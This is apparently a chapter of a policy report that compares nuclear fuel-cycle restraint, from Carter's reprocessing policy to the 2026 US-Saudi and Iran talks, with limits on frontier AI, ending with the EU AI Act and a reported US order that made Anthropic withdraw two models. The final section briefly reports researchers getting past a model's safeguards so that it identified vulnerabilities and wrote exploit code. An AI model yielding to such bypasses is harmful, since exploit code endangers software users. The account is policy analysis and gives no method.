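Brazil got much less than it had ordered. It completed only one reactor under the agreement, at Angra in 2000, and never built the reprocessing plant. Meanwhile its armed forces ran a secret enrichment programme outside safeguards, which the president revealed in 1987. American suspicion of Brazil's intentions was therefore well founded. But Bandarra stresses that the civil programme had its own institutions and budget. Cancelling the German sale might therefore not have stopped the secret work.

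### Japan and the Tokai plant

Carter applied his policy to the United States first. He deferred commercial reprocessing indefinitely, so a nearly complete private plant at Barnwell, South Carolina, never opened. He then asked other countries to pause while experts looked for safer fuel cycles.

Japan was about to start operating its first reprocessing plant, at Tokai, north-east of Tokyo. Costello (2003), in *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, puts the plant's cost at $200 million. TEPCO's *History and current status of reprocessing agreements* says it could process 210 tonnes of spent fuel a year. Most of that fuel had come from the United States, which could therefore refuse to let Japan reprocess it. Yet in the late 1960s American officials had urged Japan to build the plant, according to a briefing paper published by the National Security Archive.

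Prime Minister Takeo Fukuda called the matter one of "life or death". His envoy, the nuclear executive Ryukichi Imai, argued that Japan had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty for the benefits of Article IV and that Washington now seemed about to deny them. But he also suggested limiting reprocessing to the United States, the Soviet Union, West Germany and Japan.

The immediate commercial case was weak. The National Security Archive's *Japan Announces Policy Change on Plutonium Overhang* (2018) records Imai's admission that plutonium was not yet an economic fuel and that Japan had no need to commercialise it soon. Japan wanted the technology for breeder reactors, which make more plutonium than they burn and might one day reduce its dependence on imported oil. A few years later, a Japanese research institute found that the country did not need the second, larger reprocessing plant it was planning.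 The government was mainly defending an option for the future, though a finished plant and national pride were also at stake.

American officials considered altering Tokai so that it could never produce pure plutonium, only a mixture with uranium. This would have delayed the opening, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission warned that anyone with a suitable facility might separate the plutonium from the mixture within days. In the end Carter let the plant open unaltered, on these terms:

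- It could reprocess up to 99 tonnes of American-supplied fuel over two years, while Japan studied the mixed process.
- Japan would postpone a plant to turn the plutonium into a form usable in fuel. It had already paid $5 million of that plant's $15 million price.
- Japan would make no major move towards the second reprocessing plant, with a planned capacity of 1,500 tonnes, while the international study lasted.

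The ceiling was less than a quarter of what Tokai could in theory process in two years. The limit had little practical effect, since Japan had reprocessed only about 79 tonnes by November 1980. The United States extended the arrangement and in January 1981 allowed another 50 tonnes. That October, the Reagan administration relaxed American control over the plant (National Security Archive, 2019). Carter had delayed the larger project by several years but had not secured a lasting limit on Japan's right to reprocess.

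### The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978

Congress tried to turn the new policy into general rules with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which Carter signed in March 1978. The act made American nuclear exports to states without nuclear weapons conditional on IAEA safeguards over all their civil nuclear work. It also told the president to renegotiate existing agreements so that customers would need American consent to reprocess fuel of American origin. Customers that refused the new terms could lose their supplies.

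Much reprocessing business depended on that consent. Gerald Oplinger, of Carter's National Security Council staff, calculated that it was needed for virtually all the fuel for Japan's planned second plant and for more than half of what the new French and British plants could reprocess. Japan had also agreed to pay 27 per cent of the construction costs of the new European plants. If Washington had stopped the shipments, Japan would have lost money on those plants, and their owners would have lost one of their largest customers.

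Schmidt called the legislation an "unfriendly act" and a "breach of law". The Japanese resented having to ask permission for each shipment to Europe. Carter applied the law leniently, and he and his successors renewed an exemption for the Euratom countries every year until a new agreement took effect in 1996. India would not accept full safeguards, and its dispute with the United States ended in 1982, when France replaced the United States as the supplier of fuel to the American-built reactors at Tarapur.

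Carter's advisers disagreed about how much power the United States still had over its allies. Gerard Smith, his ambassador for non-proliferation, thought that allies already saw the United States as an "unreliable supplier" and that further pressure would badly damage relations with Japan and achieve little. Oplinger replied that firm use of the consent rights would make the new reprocessing plants a doubtful investment. He also saw little evidence that allied governments, as opposed to their nuclear officials, considered the issue urgent. Nobody can say who was right, because the United States never used its full power against a close ally.

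### The International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation

Carter had hoped shared technical work would persuade governments where pressure had not. The evaluation, known as INFCE, began in Washington in October 1977 with delegates from 40 countries and four international organisations. Eight working groups studied uranium supplies, enrichment, assured supply, reprocessing, breeder reactors, spent fuel, waste and alternative reactor designs. *INFCE and US non-proliferation policy* (1980) counts 61 meetings and 519 experts from 46 countries. The IAEA Bulletin reports that the agency copied about 25,000 pages for them before the final conference in Vienna in February 1980.

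Washington wanted the experts to identify fuel cycles that did not give states access to bomb material. The experts declined to rank fuel cycles by risk and found no technical change that would make reprocessing safe. Not all of them accepted the American view that burning plutonium in ordinary reactors was a waste of money. The IAEA was able to cite the evaluation in support of a major expansion of nuclear power.

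The design of the exercise made a stricter result unlikely. *State of and problems in the nuclear power fuel cycle* (Morozov, Troyanov and colleagues, 1980) describes the exercise's purpose as a broad examination rather than a negotiation, so no government had to trade concessions. Many participants also had plants to defend. Japan and Britain, both committed to reprocessing, chaired the group that studied it. French and British companies hoped to sell reprocessing to Japan at high prices, while developing countries wanted to keep their choices open. According to one American paper, the Europeans insisted on the "intellectually dishonest" conclusion that separated plutonium was not much riskier than spent fuel.

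Despite these interests, the experts' conclusion that there was no technical remedy was a real finding, and the American regulator's doubts about the mixed process at Tokai supported it. Governments still had to decide who should be allowed to reprocess, a political choice that the evaluation had no authority to make. Supporters of reprocessing soon cited the reports as proof that the United States now agreed with them. In *Summary of INFCE Overview Report*, the American official Edward Hanrahan drafted a statement for his agency to use in reply.

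The study gave Japan a reason to postpone its second plant. When it ended, Japan and France pressed Washington to make the decisions it had put off. Smith proposed giving close allies with advanced nuclear programmes general permission for years at a time, and Carter let him begin talks in the summer of 1980. When colleagues called this discriminatory, Smith answered that American policy had always discriminated. He wrote that the alternative was to export nothing or to treat Iraq and Libya like Japan and West Germany.

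Carter lost the election that November, but Reagan's government followed a similar course. An agreement that Congress approved in 1988 gave Japan advance consent to reprocess American-supplied fuel. South Korea, whose agreement with Washington did not allow reprocessing, was still asking in 2017 why it could not do what Japan did.

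## The nuclear record, 2003 to 2026: guaranteed fuel in exchange for restraint

President Carter's promise of American uranium did not persuade Brazil to give up its own fuel cycle. After 2003 governments tried again with broader guarantees, because enrichment technology was spreading through a black market that export controls had missed. In February 2003 IAEA inspectors visited an unfinished enrichment plant at Natanz that Iran had built in secret. In December Libya renounced a weapons programme that relied on centrifuges from the network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. Glaser (2009), in *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, attributes most of the debate that followed to the fear that many more countries would acquire enrichment plants.

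| Offer | What a state would get | What it would give up | Size and cost | Use by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bush's proposal, 2004 | Reliable fuel at a reasonable price | Enrichment and reprocessing | No stockpile, no budget | No contracts |
| IAEA expert report, 2005 | Five options, from better contracts to shared plants | Only what it agreed to | No budget | Groundwork for later reserves |
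| Global Nuclear Energy Partnership, 2006 | Fuel on lease, with removal of the spent fuel | At first both technologies, from 2007 nothing | $250 million requested for the first year | No fuel delivered |
| Russian reserve at Angarsk, 2010 | The right to buy fuel after a political cut-off | Nothing | 120 tonnes, at Russia's expense | No known withdrawals |
| IAEA fuel bank in Kazakhstan, stocked in 2019 | The right to buy fuel as a last resort | Nothing | 90 tonnes, about $150 million | No known withdrawals |

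By the time there was any fuel in store, the guarantors had stopped asking for restraint in return.

### Bush's line between countries

In *Remarks at the National Defense University* on February 11, 2004, President Bush (2004) asked the 40 exporting states in the Nuclear Suppliers Group not to sell enrichment or reprocessing equipment to countries without "full-scale, functioning" plants. In return, exporters would provide fuel at a reasonable price to states that renounced both technologies. USINFO (2004), a US government news service, reported that in May an American ambassador, Jackie Sanders, defended the plan to members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and argued that new plants had no economic justification.

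The plan depended on exporters, and the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, pointed out that the suppliers' club did not include Pakistan or North Korea. The plan would therefore not have bound Pakistan, from which Khan had been selling. RFE/RL (2004) expected controversy because the plan undercut the help with civil nuclear power that the treaty promises to states without weapons. NRDC, an American environmental group, called the plan highly discriminatory in *The Bush Proposals to Curb Nuclear Proliferation*, but agreed that shared fuel supplies could make national enrichment unnecessary and that reprocessing lost money.

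In June 2004 the G8 countries agreed to start no new transfers of the technology for a year, and they renewed the pause annually. But the suppliers' club decides by consensus, and Canada would not accept a permanent ban that might stop it from enriching its own uranium. The United States stopped seeking a ban in 2008, and in 2011 the club adopted conditions instead. According to the Arms Control Association's (2026) analysis of the Saudi agreement, a buyer should have safeguards on all its nuclear material and an Additional Protocol, a type of agreement introduced in 1997 that lets inspectors visit more places at short notice. A comparable regional arrangement is acceptable until the Protocol is in place, and the guidelines are not binding.

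### Five options and a partnership

ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, wanted a rule that treated countries alike. He appointed experts from 26 countries, who met over seven months under Bruno Pellaud, a former head of IAEA safeguards. Their report, *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), lists five approaches in rough order of ambition. Governments could strengthen the existing market through long-term contracts, fuel leasing and commercial reserves. They could also have the IAEA guarantee supply, persuade owners to turn national plants into multinational ones, or build new plants jointly. If nuclear power expanded greatly, whole regions might share a fuel cycle.

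All five were voluntary. The experts also thought the market for enriched uranium already worked well, and cited a Finnish power station that had bought uranium from mines in seven countries within two years. A customer with that much choice has little need for a guarantee. ElBaradei separately proposed a five-year halt to new enrichment and reprocessing plants, but Iran opposed it, as did Japan, which was about to test its large plant at Rokkasho.

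The Global Nuclear Energy Partnership, which the US Department of Energy launched in February 2006, was more expensive and offered more. A few countries with advanced industries would lease fuel to the rest, take it back after use, reprocess it and burn the plutonium in new reactors. They would thus have taken customers' waste, which Carter had refused to do for Brazil in 1977. The offer might have attracted many customers. The Congressional Research Service's *Managing the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2012) counted 548 reactors under construction, planned or proposed, excluding the latest American applications.

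In the first version, customers were to do without enrichment and reprocessing. But under the principles that 16 countries signed in September 2007, no participant would give up any rights. The American half of the scheme needed reprocessing plants and reactors that Congress was reluctant to pay for, and the Obama administration cancelled that half in 2009. The partnership continues under another name as a forum for discussion.

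### The reserves at Angarsk and Oskemen

Russia and the IAEA set up the first physical reserve in 2010. It holds 120 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at Angarsk in Siberia, enough for two full cores of a large reactor. An IAEA member without nuclear weapons may apply to buy from it at the market price if a supplier has cut the country off for political reasons and all its peaceful nuclear work is under safeguards. Russia also runs an enrichment centre at Angarsk in which other countries can buy shares, but they get no access to the technology.

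The IAEA's own bank began in 2006, when the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American foundation, offered $50 million on condition that governments gave $100 million more. World Nuclear News' *IAEA and Kazakhstan agree to create nuclear fuel bank* lists the donors as the United States, the EU, the UAE, Kuwait, Norway and Kazakhstan, and their money covered the first ten years. Deliveries in October and December 2019 filled the store at the Ulba plant in Oskemen. The IAEA describes the bank as a last resort for a state that cannot get fuel on the market "or by any other means". NucNet also mentions a British guarantee of enrichment services, which involves no stockpile.

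The bank's 90 tonnes would fill one large reactor or reload it three times. The world has more than 400 power reactors, so the bank could help one country through one dispute but not replace a major supplier. Somebody must still make the uranium compound into fuel rods of the right design, and most routes out of Kazakhstan cross Russia or China. A state with an unresolved safeguards case before the IAEA's board cannot buy from the bank. That rule excludes Iran, whose programme had prompted much of the effort.

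### How other states replied

In February 2004 Brazil was still completing an enrichment plant at Resende, Argentina had stopped enriching at Pilcaniyeu, and South Africa had closed its plants in the 1990s. None of the three clearly had the full-scale, functioning plant that Bush's rule required. Canada and Australia mined a large part of the world's uranium and sold it unenriched. All five therefore risked being excluded under a rule that other governments had set to suit their own industries.

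Brazil went ahead and opened Resende in 2006. Its 2008 defence strategy ruled out further treaty restrictions until the nuclear-weapon states made progress on disarmament. In *Multilateral nuclear fuel cycle arrangements* (2005), a paper for that year's treaty conference, Argentina stated its firm support for the non-proliferation regime. In August 2006, six months after the American partnership appeared, Argentina announced it would reopen Pilcaniyeu. South Africa declined to join the partnership because exporting raw uranium and buying it back as fuel conflicted with its policy of processing minerals at home.

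Canada and Australia joined in 2007, after the text had stopped requiring restraint, and both made clear that they would not take other countries' nuclear waste. In 2006, Australia's government had asked a panel whether the country should enrich uranium. The panel estimated that processing all Australian uranium at home could add A$1.8 billion of value a year, but found high commercial and technical barriers to entry. Both countries were defending the option to enrich, though neither has built a commercial enrichment plant.

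The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of more than a hundred mostly developing countries, rejected any attempt to discourage peaceful nuclear work on the ground that it was "sensitive". In June 2009 its members on the IAEA's board kept ElBaradei from developing detailed fuel-bank plans. That November the board approved the Russian reserve by 23 votes to 8, with Argentina, Brazil and South Africa voting against. All three abstained a year later, when the board approved the IAEA bank by 28 votes to none.

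Cost does not easily explain these votes, because the reserves took nothing from anyone. The opponents feared that once fuel was guaranteed, exporters could argue that no new country needed its own plant, and a voluntary arrangement could become mandatory. Bush's speech gave them grounds for this fear.

The speech's exemption for countries with working plants also gave other countries a reason to get one running in time to qualify. Argentina's announcement fits that pattern, though the country also had plans to expand nuclear power. The AI treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues exempts existing models, which would give developers a similar reason to hurry.

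### The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The clearest success for restraint came from an ordinary bilateral agreement between the United States and the UAE. American law requires a nuclear cooperation agreement, called a 123 agreement after Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, before companies can export reactors or fuel. In its 2009 agreement, the UAE promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel on its territory. American officials call this commitment the "gold standard".

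The UAE then bought four reactors from South Korea for about $20 billion, and the last entered service at Barakah in 2024. In 2012 it signed contracts worth about $3 billion with six foreign companies for the first fifteen years of fuel, or about $50 million a year for each reactor. With several suppliers, it had little reason to fear that any one would cut it off. It had no enrichment plant to close, and it gained American goodwill and easier access to technology. It also obtained a clause letting it reopen the terms if the United States gives another country in the region a better deal.

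For more than a decade, Washington offered much the same bargain to Saudi Arabia, which also had no enrichment plant, but Saudi Arabia refused. Its energy minister said in 2023 that the country would develop the "entire nuclear fuel cycle", including fuel for export. Its crown prince had said in 2018 that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, Saudi Arabia would follow as soon as possible.

The United States gave way in an agreement signed in July 2026. The two governments will spend two years studying whether enrichment in Saudi Arabia would be commercially viable. If they then agree in writing, a plant could enrich uranium to 5 per cent, and after a further study to 20 per cent. One option is an American-run "black box", a plant whose machines Saudi staff could not examine. The United States has never supplied enrichment technology to a country without nuclear weapons. *Trump Adds Conditions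 to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Saudi Arabia may enrich alone or with another partner after ten years if the study goes against enrichment. The United States also dropped its demand for an Additional Protocol.

Commercial interests favoured the concession. Al-Monitor (2026) values the roughly 30-year deal, which would involve Westinghouse reactors, at tens of billions of dollars. Supporters argued that Russia or China would otherwise supply the kingdom. The Arms Control Association doubts this, since neither has so far supplied it with enrichment technology and Russia prefers to sell reactors with a lifetime supply of fuel. But a supplier that wants a sale cannot easily insist on restraint, as West Germany's deal with Brazil had already shown.

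On December 3, 2026, *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), from AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, predicted that the agreement would come into force within the month. President Trump has said it depends on Saudi Arabia recognising Israel, though the text contains no such condition. A new Congress with Democratic majorities could still obstruct its implementation. If the agreement survives, the UAE will have grounds to invoke its clause, which could end the best example of voluntary restraint.

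### South Korea

South Korea gave up enrichment and reprocessing in a 1992 declaration with North Korea, which North Korea then violated. Its 2015 agreement with the United States allowed it to enrich below 20 per cent only if a joint commission agreed, and for ten years the commission did not. In November 2025 Trump reversed the American position and announced support for a process leading to civil enrichment and reprocessing. As of September 2026 the two governments were negotiating the scope of an enrichment programme, which the Arms Control Association expects to go ahead without American technology.

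South Korea has a better economic case for such a programme than Saudi Arabia. It runs 26 reactors, has been buying about a third of its enriched uranium from Russia, and is running out of room for spent fuel. But its officials have long compared their position with Japan's, and whether that comparison is fair does not depend on the price of uranium. The programme would also bring South Korea closer to a bomb when roughly three quarters of the public tell pollsters they want one.

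### Iran before and after the 2026 war

Iran has refused more offers than any other country. In 2005 Russia proposed to enrich uranium for it in a joint venture on Russian soil. A year later the five permanent members of the Security Council and Germany offered guaranteed fuel and help with modern reactors. Neither persuaded Iran to permanently give up enrichment. The 2015 agreement worked for a time because it let Iran keep about 5,000 centrifuges and enrich to 3.67 per cent. Trump withdrew the United States from it in 2018, and Iran later enriched to 60 per cent.

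The most generous reported offer was free nuclear fuel forever if Iran gave up enrichment. Roic AI (2026), a financial-data site, attributes this account to a senior American official and dates Iran's refusal to June 2025, the month the United States bombed the plants at Natanz and Fordow and the facilities at Isfahan. The account comes from one side, and Iran may have had little trust in a promise of free fuel from a government that had left the last agreement.

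The two sides gave inconsistent accounts of the talks in February 2026. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said on February 20 that the Americans had not asked for zero enrichment, according to Reuters' *US not seeking zero enrichment in talks, Iran's foreign minister says* (2026). Six days later, American negotiators were demanding that Iran dismantle its three main sites, hand its enriched uranium to the United States and accept terms with no expiry date, according to *In Iran Talks, U.S. Brings Tough Demands, Growing Military Presence* (Faucon, Ward and Holliday, 2026). Iran offered to enrich to only 1.5 per cent or to pause for some years, but would not accept a permanent end to enrichment or send its uranium abroad. The Omani mediator nevertheless saw "significant progress" (WYSU, 2026).

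Israel and the United States attacked Iran on February 28. A ceasefire followed on April 8, and on June 18 Iran and the United States signed the *Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding* (2026), which declared an end to the fighting and left enrichment to later talks. Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* reports that Trump had by then softened his demand and was willing to accept a 15-year suspension of enrichment instead of a permanent ban. Iran was open to a shorter suspension. AFP's *Iran insists on nuclear enrichment under any deal with US* reports that Iran's official news agency maintained that the final agreement must include the country's right to enrich and to keep its enriched uranium.

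The talks missed their August deadline. In October Vice President Vance asked Iran for something "meaningful" on enrichment capacity, but it was unclear whether he had abandoned the demand for zero enrichment or was describing a first step (Al-Monitor's *US enrichment stance unclear as Vance urges 'meaningful' Iran cuts* (2026)). On November 11 the head of Iran's security council repeated that no enriched uranium would leave the country (RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*). In early December Araghchi said that diplomacy was still open but that Iran did not trust the United States (Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026)).

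The American strikes of June 2025 had already stopped Iran's enrichment, but neither they nor the 2026 war had made Iran renounce it. Iran's formal position on the right to enrich was about the same as before the war, while the American demand had moved from a permanent ban towards a long pause.

### What a national enrichment plant costs

Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU), which express how much effort it takes to separate the two kinds of uranium. Suppose that a reactor of 1,000 megawatts needs 20 tonnes of fuel a year, which is one of the IAEA bank's 30-tonne reloads every eighteen months. If the fuel is 4.5 per cent uranium-235 and the waste stream contains 0.25 per cent, each kilogram of fuel requires

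(4.5 − 0.25) ÷ (0.711 − 0.25) ≈ 9.2 kilograms

of natural uranium and about 6.9 SWU. The reactor therefore uses about 184 tonnes of natural uranium and 137,000 SWU a year. At $200 per SWU, roughly the price in 2025, enrichment costs about $27 million.

Modern centrifuge plants spread the costs of design, security and staff over several million SWU a year, which a plant serving one reactor cannot do. If the smaller plant's costs came to $350 per SWU, an illustrative figure, its owner would spend about $20 million a year more than it would buying abroad. That is about 4 per cent of the roughly $470 million a year that the reactor's electricity would bring in at $60 per megawatt-hour. A government that wants its own plant can easily afford this, so a subsidy on foreign fuel is unlikely to change its mind.

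The comparison also depends on the price of enrichment. In 2018 a SWU cost around $40, and the same plant would have lost more than $42 million a year. Prices recovered after Russia invaded Ukraine. According to RSIS (2026), a Singapore institute, Russia has more than 40 per cent of the world's enrichment capacity, and the coming American ban on Russian uranium has led some countries to consider national plants as insurance. For a country with many reactors, such a plant might even be economical. South Korea's 26 reactors would use well over 3 million SWU a year, enough for an efficient plant.

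Some national programmes have little capacity for conversion, the chemical step that prepares uranium for enrichment. WISE Uranium Project's *World Nuclear Fuel Facilities*, updated in January 2026, lists capacities of 15,000 tonnes a year for France's largest plant and 9,200 for Canada's, but 193 for Iran's and 64 for Argentina's. At full output, the Iranian plant could supply about one large reactor and the Argentine plant about a third of one.

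Iran's centrifuges fell much further short. Before the 2015 agreement Iran had installed about 19,000, most of them an early type that produces a little under one SWU a year. Together they could have done about an eighth of the enrichment needed for one 1,000-megawatt reactor. Iran's only power reactor, at Bushehr, runs on Russian fuel anyway. But enriching natural uranium for one bomb takes only about 5,000 SWU, so the same machines could have made enough material for about three bombs a year. Sanctions cost Iran far more than the equipment did. By 2013 the analysts Ali Vaez and Karim Sadjadpour put the lost oil revenue and foreign investment at more than $100 billion.

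### Rokkasho and the price of stopping

Japan's second reprocessing plant, which Carter had persuaded it to postpone, shows a different problem. Construction at Rokkasho began in 1993, and the owner, Japan Nuclear Fuel, expected to finish in 1997 for about 760 billion yen. In 2024 it postponed completion for the twenty-seventh time, to March 2027. Construction now costs more than 3 trillion yen. With forty years of operation and dismantling, the total is about 15 trillion yen for 32,000 tonnes of spent fuel, or

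15 × 10¹² ÷ (32 × 10⁶) ≈ 470,000 yen per kilogram,

which is about $3,100 at 150 yen to the dollar. About seven kilograms of spent fuel yield the plutonium for one kilogram of new fuel, so that plutonium costs around $22,000. The uranium and enrichment for a kilogram of ordinary fuel cost about $3,200, with natural uranium at $200 a kilogram. Reprocessing does reduce the volume of the most dangerous waste, but it would have to save an enormous amount on disposal to make up the difference.

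Japan knew the plant was uneconomic. In 2004 its Atomic Energy Commission estimated that a fuel cycle with reprocessing would cost 1.6 yen per kilowatt-hour, compared with 0.9 to 1.1 yen for burying spent fuel directly. It then added 0.9 to 1.5 yen to the burial estimate for the cost of changing policy. Aomori prefecture had accepted spent fuel at Rokkasho on the understanding that the plant would reprocess it, and could demand the fuel's removal if the government cancelled the plant. Power stations with full storage pools might then have had to shut down.

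Money therefore helps explain Japan's persistence, though not because reprocessing is profitable. The country had built its waste arrangements around the plant and would have faced large immediate costs if it had stopped. A buyer of guaranteed foreign fuel would still have had to deal with its spent fuel. Frontier AI companies face a similar obstacle because they would still owe payments on their long-term computing contracts if they cancelled the work.

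### Who built plants and who stopped

In *Almost nuclear*, Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015) collected data on enrichment and reprocessing plants from 1939 to 2012. They found that 31 countries had operated at least one, and that ten of these went on to build nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann's *Nuclear Latency Dataset* lists 253 plants and records whether the owner used each one for military purposes or may have built it in secret. The count includes laboratories and pilot plants, so it shows how many states acquired the technology, not how many could fuel a power station.

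About a dozen of the 31 no longer had a working plant by 2012. Sweden and Yugoslavia closed theirs as they lost interest in weapons. A group of countries owned Belgium's plant and stopped reprocessing there in 1974, and Italy's closed as the country turned away from nuclear power. Taiwan gave way to American pressure. Iraq lost its plants to war and inspectors, and Libya gave up its equipment in exchange for better relations and an end to sanctions.

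States give up these technologies fairly often. Most that did had small plants with no large industry behind them, and had either decided they no longer needed them or come under heavy pressure from an ally or an enemy. Nearly all stopped before the post-2003 guarantees existed, so the data cannot show whether such guarantees would have helped. The data also exclude countries such as the UAE, which never started.

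### Why states refuse

Profit explains very little about which countries have pursued enrichment. Canada and Australia, with large mines and strong industries, had the best commercial reasons to enrich uranium but did not. Iran kept enriching at a huge loss. Saudi Arabia talks of exporting fuel, but an international survey of uranium resources described its deposits as "severely uneconomic" to mine. Commerce has mattered more to sellers, who have repeatedly relaxed their conditions to win orders.

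Fear of losing supplies is a better explanation, and Iran's history gives it some support. In the 1970s the Shah lent France $1 billion for the Eurodif enrichment plant and took a share in it. Iran's revolutionary government cancelled its uranium purchases and later asked for the uranium, which France refused to deliver. The dispute lasted until 1991. But a state that mainly feared a cut-off could buy several years' fuel and store it, since uranium keeps well and takes up little space. Iran could have done this for much less than it lost through sanctions. Access to a foreign AI model would be harder to secure, because the owner can withdraw it at any time unless the customer holds a copy.

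Wanting the option to build weapons explains Iran's choices better. Iran had too few centrifuges to fuel power reactors but enough to make material for bombs, and power reactors do not use uranium enriched to 60 per cent. Mohammad Ghaedi, a political scientist quoted by DW, argues that Iran keeps the option of nuclear deterrence as long as its centrifuges run. Evidence of intent still has to be read carefully. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Negotiations with Iran* criticises the American envoy Steve Witkoff for treating fuel for a research reactor as a step towards a bomb, although Iran would first have had to convert the fuel back into gas. Saudi Arabia's leaders have openly said that their own choices depend on whether Iran gets a bomb. A weapons motive is much less convincing for Canada, Australia or the Netherlands, and 21 of the 31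 states in the data never built a weapon.

Prestige is hard to separate from the other motives, because governments that want a plant for any reason also celebrate it. Iran, for example, has a national day of nuclear technology. Japan kept Rokkasho going through decades of embarrassment, which suggests that pride was not its main reason.

Governments raised unequal treatment in almost every case. Iran has long refused limits that do not apply to other states without nuclear weapons, South Korea compares its treatment with Japan's, and Brazil linked further restrictions to disarmament by nuclear-armed states. Even the UAE accepted its ban only with protection in case a neighbour got a better deal. The objection is probably sincere at least in part, because Argentina, Brazil and South Africa voted against a Russian fuel reserve that cost them nothing and limited none of their plans. Some governments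 may still use fairness as cover for a military interest, and Iran quite possibly does.

The UAE and Saudi Arabia are the closest thing to a controlled comparison. Both were rich, had no enrichment plant and could buy fuel more cheaply than they could make it. The UAE signed an agreement to forgo enrichment in 2009, when the Security Council was demanding that Iran stop enriching. Saudi Arabia, Iran's main regional rival, was still negotiating after the 2015 agreement had allowed Iran to continue. Giving up enrichment would have cost both countries about equally little, but by then Saudi Arabia would have been accepting a limit that Iran had escaped.

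## How governments and companies have behaved under existing limits on AI

No state has yet had to decide whether to accept a reserved tier for AI, but several milder limits are already in force. How governments and companies have responded to those limits gives some idea of how they might respond to a stricter one.

| Limit | What it stopped | For how long | What remained open |
|---|---|---|---|
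| EU duties above 10²⁵ FLOP | Nothing, if the developer meets the duties | Since August 2025 | Training and selling models of any size |
| US order to Anthropic | Foreigners' use of two models, and in practice everyone's | 19 days in June and July 2026 | Selling older models, developing new ones |
| US chip controls | Sales of the most advanced AI chips to China | Since October 2022 | Huawei's chips and, until November 2026, rented foreign ones |
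| Companies' own restraint | Single releases or abilities | Usually weeks | Nearly everything else |
| White House accord | Nothing | Since September 2026 | Training and selling models of any size |

### The EU's duties above 10²⁵ FLOP

The EU's AI Act is the only law in force that uses one of the proposed thresholds. A developer who trains a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP must notify the European Commission, test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties began in August 2025. In August 2026 the Commission gained the power to fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide yearly turnover. At Anthropic's October sales rate of $80 billion a year, the maximum fine would be $2.4 billion, about as much as the company may now spend on final training runs in a year.

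Complying costs far less. For illustration, a developer that paid 100 specialists $500,000 each to carry out these duties would spend $50 million a year. Anthropic spends nearly that much on compute in half a day.

Developers can show that they comply with the Act by signing a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, though Google complained that the Act and the code could slow AI in Europe. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Meta must still comply with the Act, but it has to show this in some other way. ByteDance, Huawei, Z.ai and Aramco, whose models have also crossed the threshold, were not on the Commission's first list of signatories. The Act covers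 them only if they offer those models in the EU.

The most prominent request for delay came in July 2025, when the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to postpone the Act's main duties for two years. They said unclear and overlapping rules were hurting European competitiveness. The Commission refused to postpone the duties on large models, but in November 2025 it proposed delaying the separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment and credit scoring, by up to sixteen months. Those rules affect far more of the companies that signed the letter, since few of them train large models. Mistral signed the code within weeks of signing the letter, so it evidently wanted a delay but was willing to accept the duties.

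Most leading American developers have accepted a compute threshold as a trigger for legal duties under the EU's AI Act. This is weak evidence of whether they would accept a ban, because the Act lets them train and sell whatever they like once they have done the required tests. The objections from Meta and European companies are more informative. They were mainly about unpredictable rules, and a treaty whose officials could lower the threshold immediately would be much less predictable than the Act.

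### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The United States went much further in June 2026, when it made Anthropic withdraw the most advanced models it sold. The company had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general sale and refused many requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners who use AI to find and repair software flaws.

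On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reports that Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, was answering the administration's request for feedback. Officials then spent about a day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House cyber director Sean Cairncross had several tense calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

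The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It barred all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign staff (Fortune, 2026). American export law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) identifies the order as an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement on a single company without first writing a general rule. The government did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening.

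The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the problem was. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in handling the weakness. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the company had "refused to fix" it. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the danger and that applying the same standard to everyone would halt new releases across the industry. But it also said the government should be able to block unsafe models under a transparent legal process.

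According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the weakness let Amazon's researchers get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7, could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but outside specialists also opposed the order. Within a week, more than 100 senior American and allied cyber experts had asked the government to lift it, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

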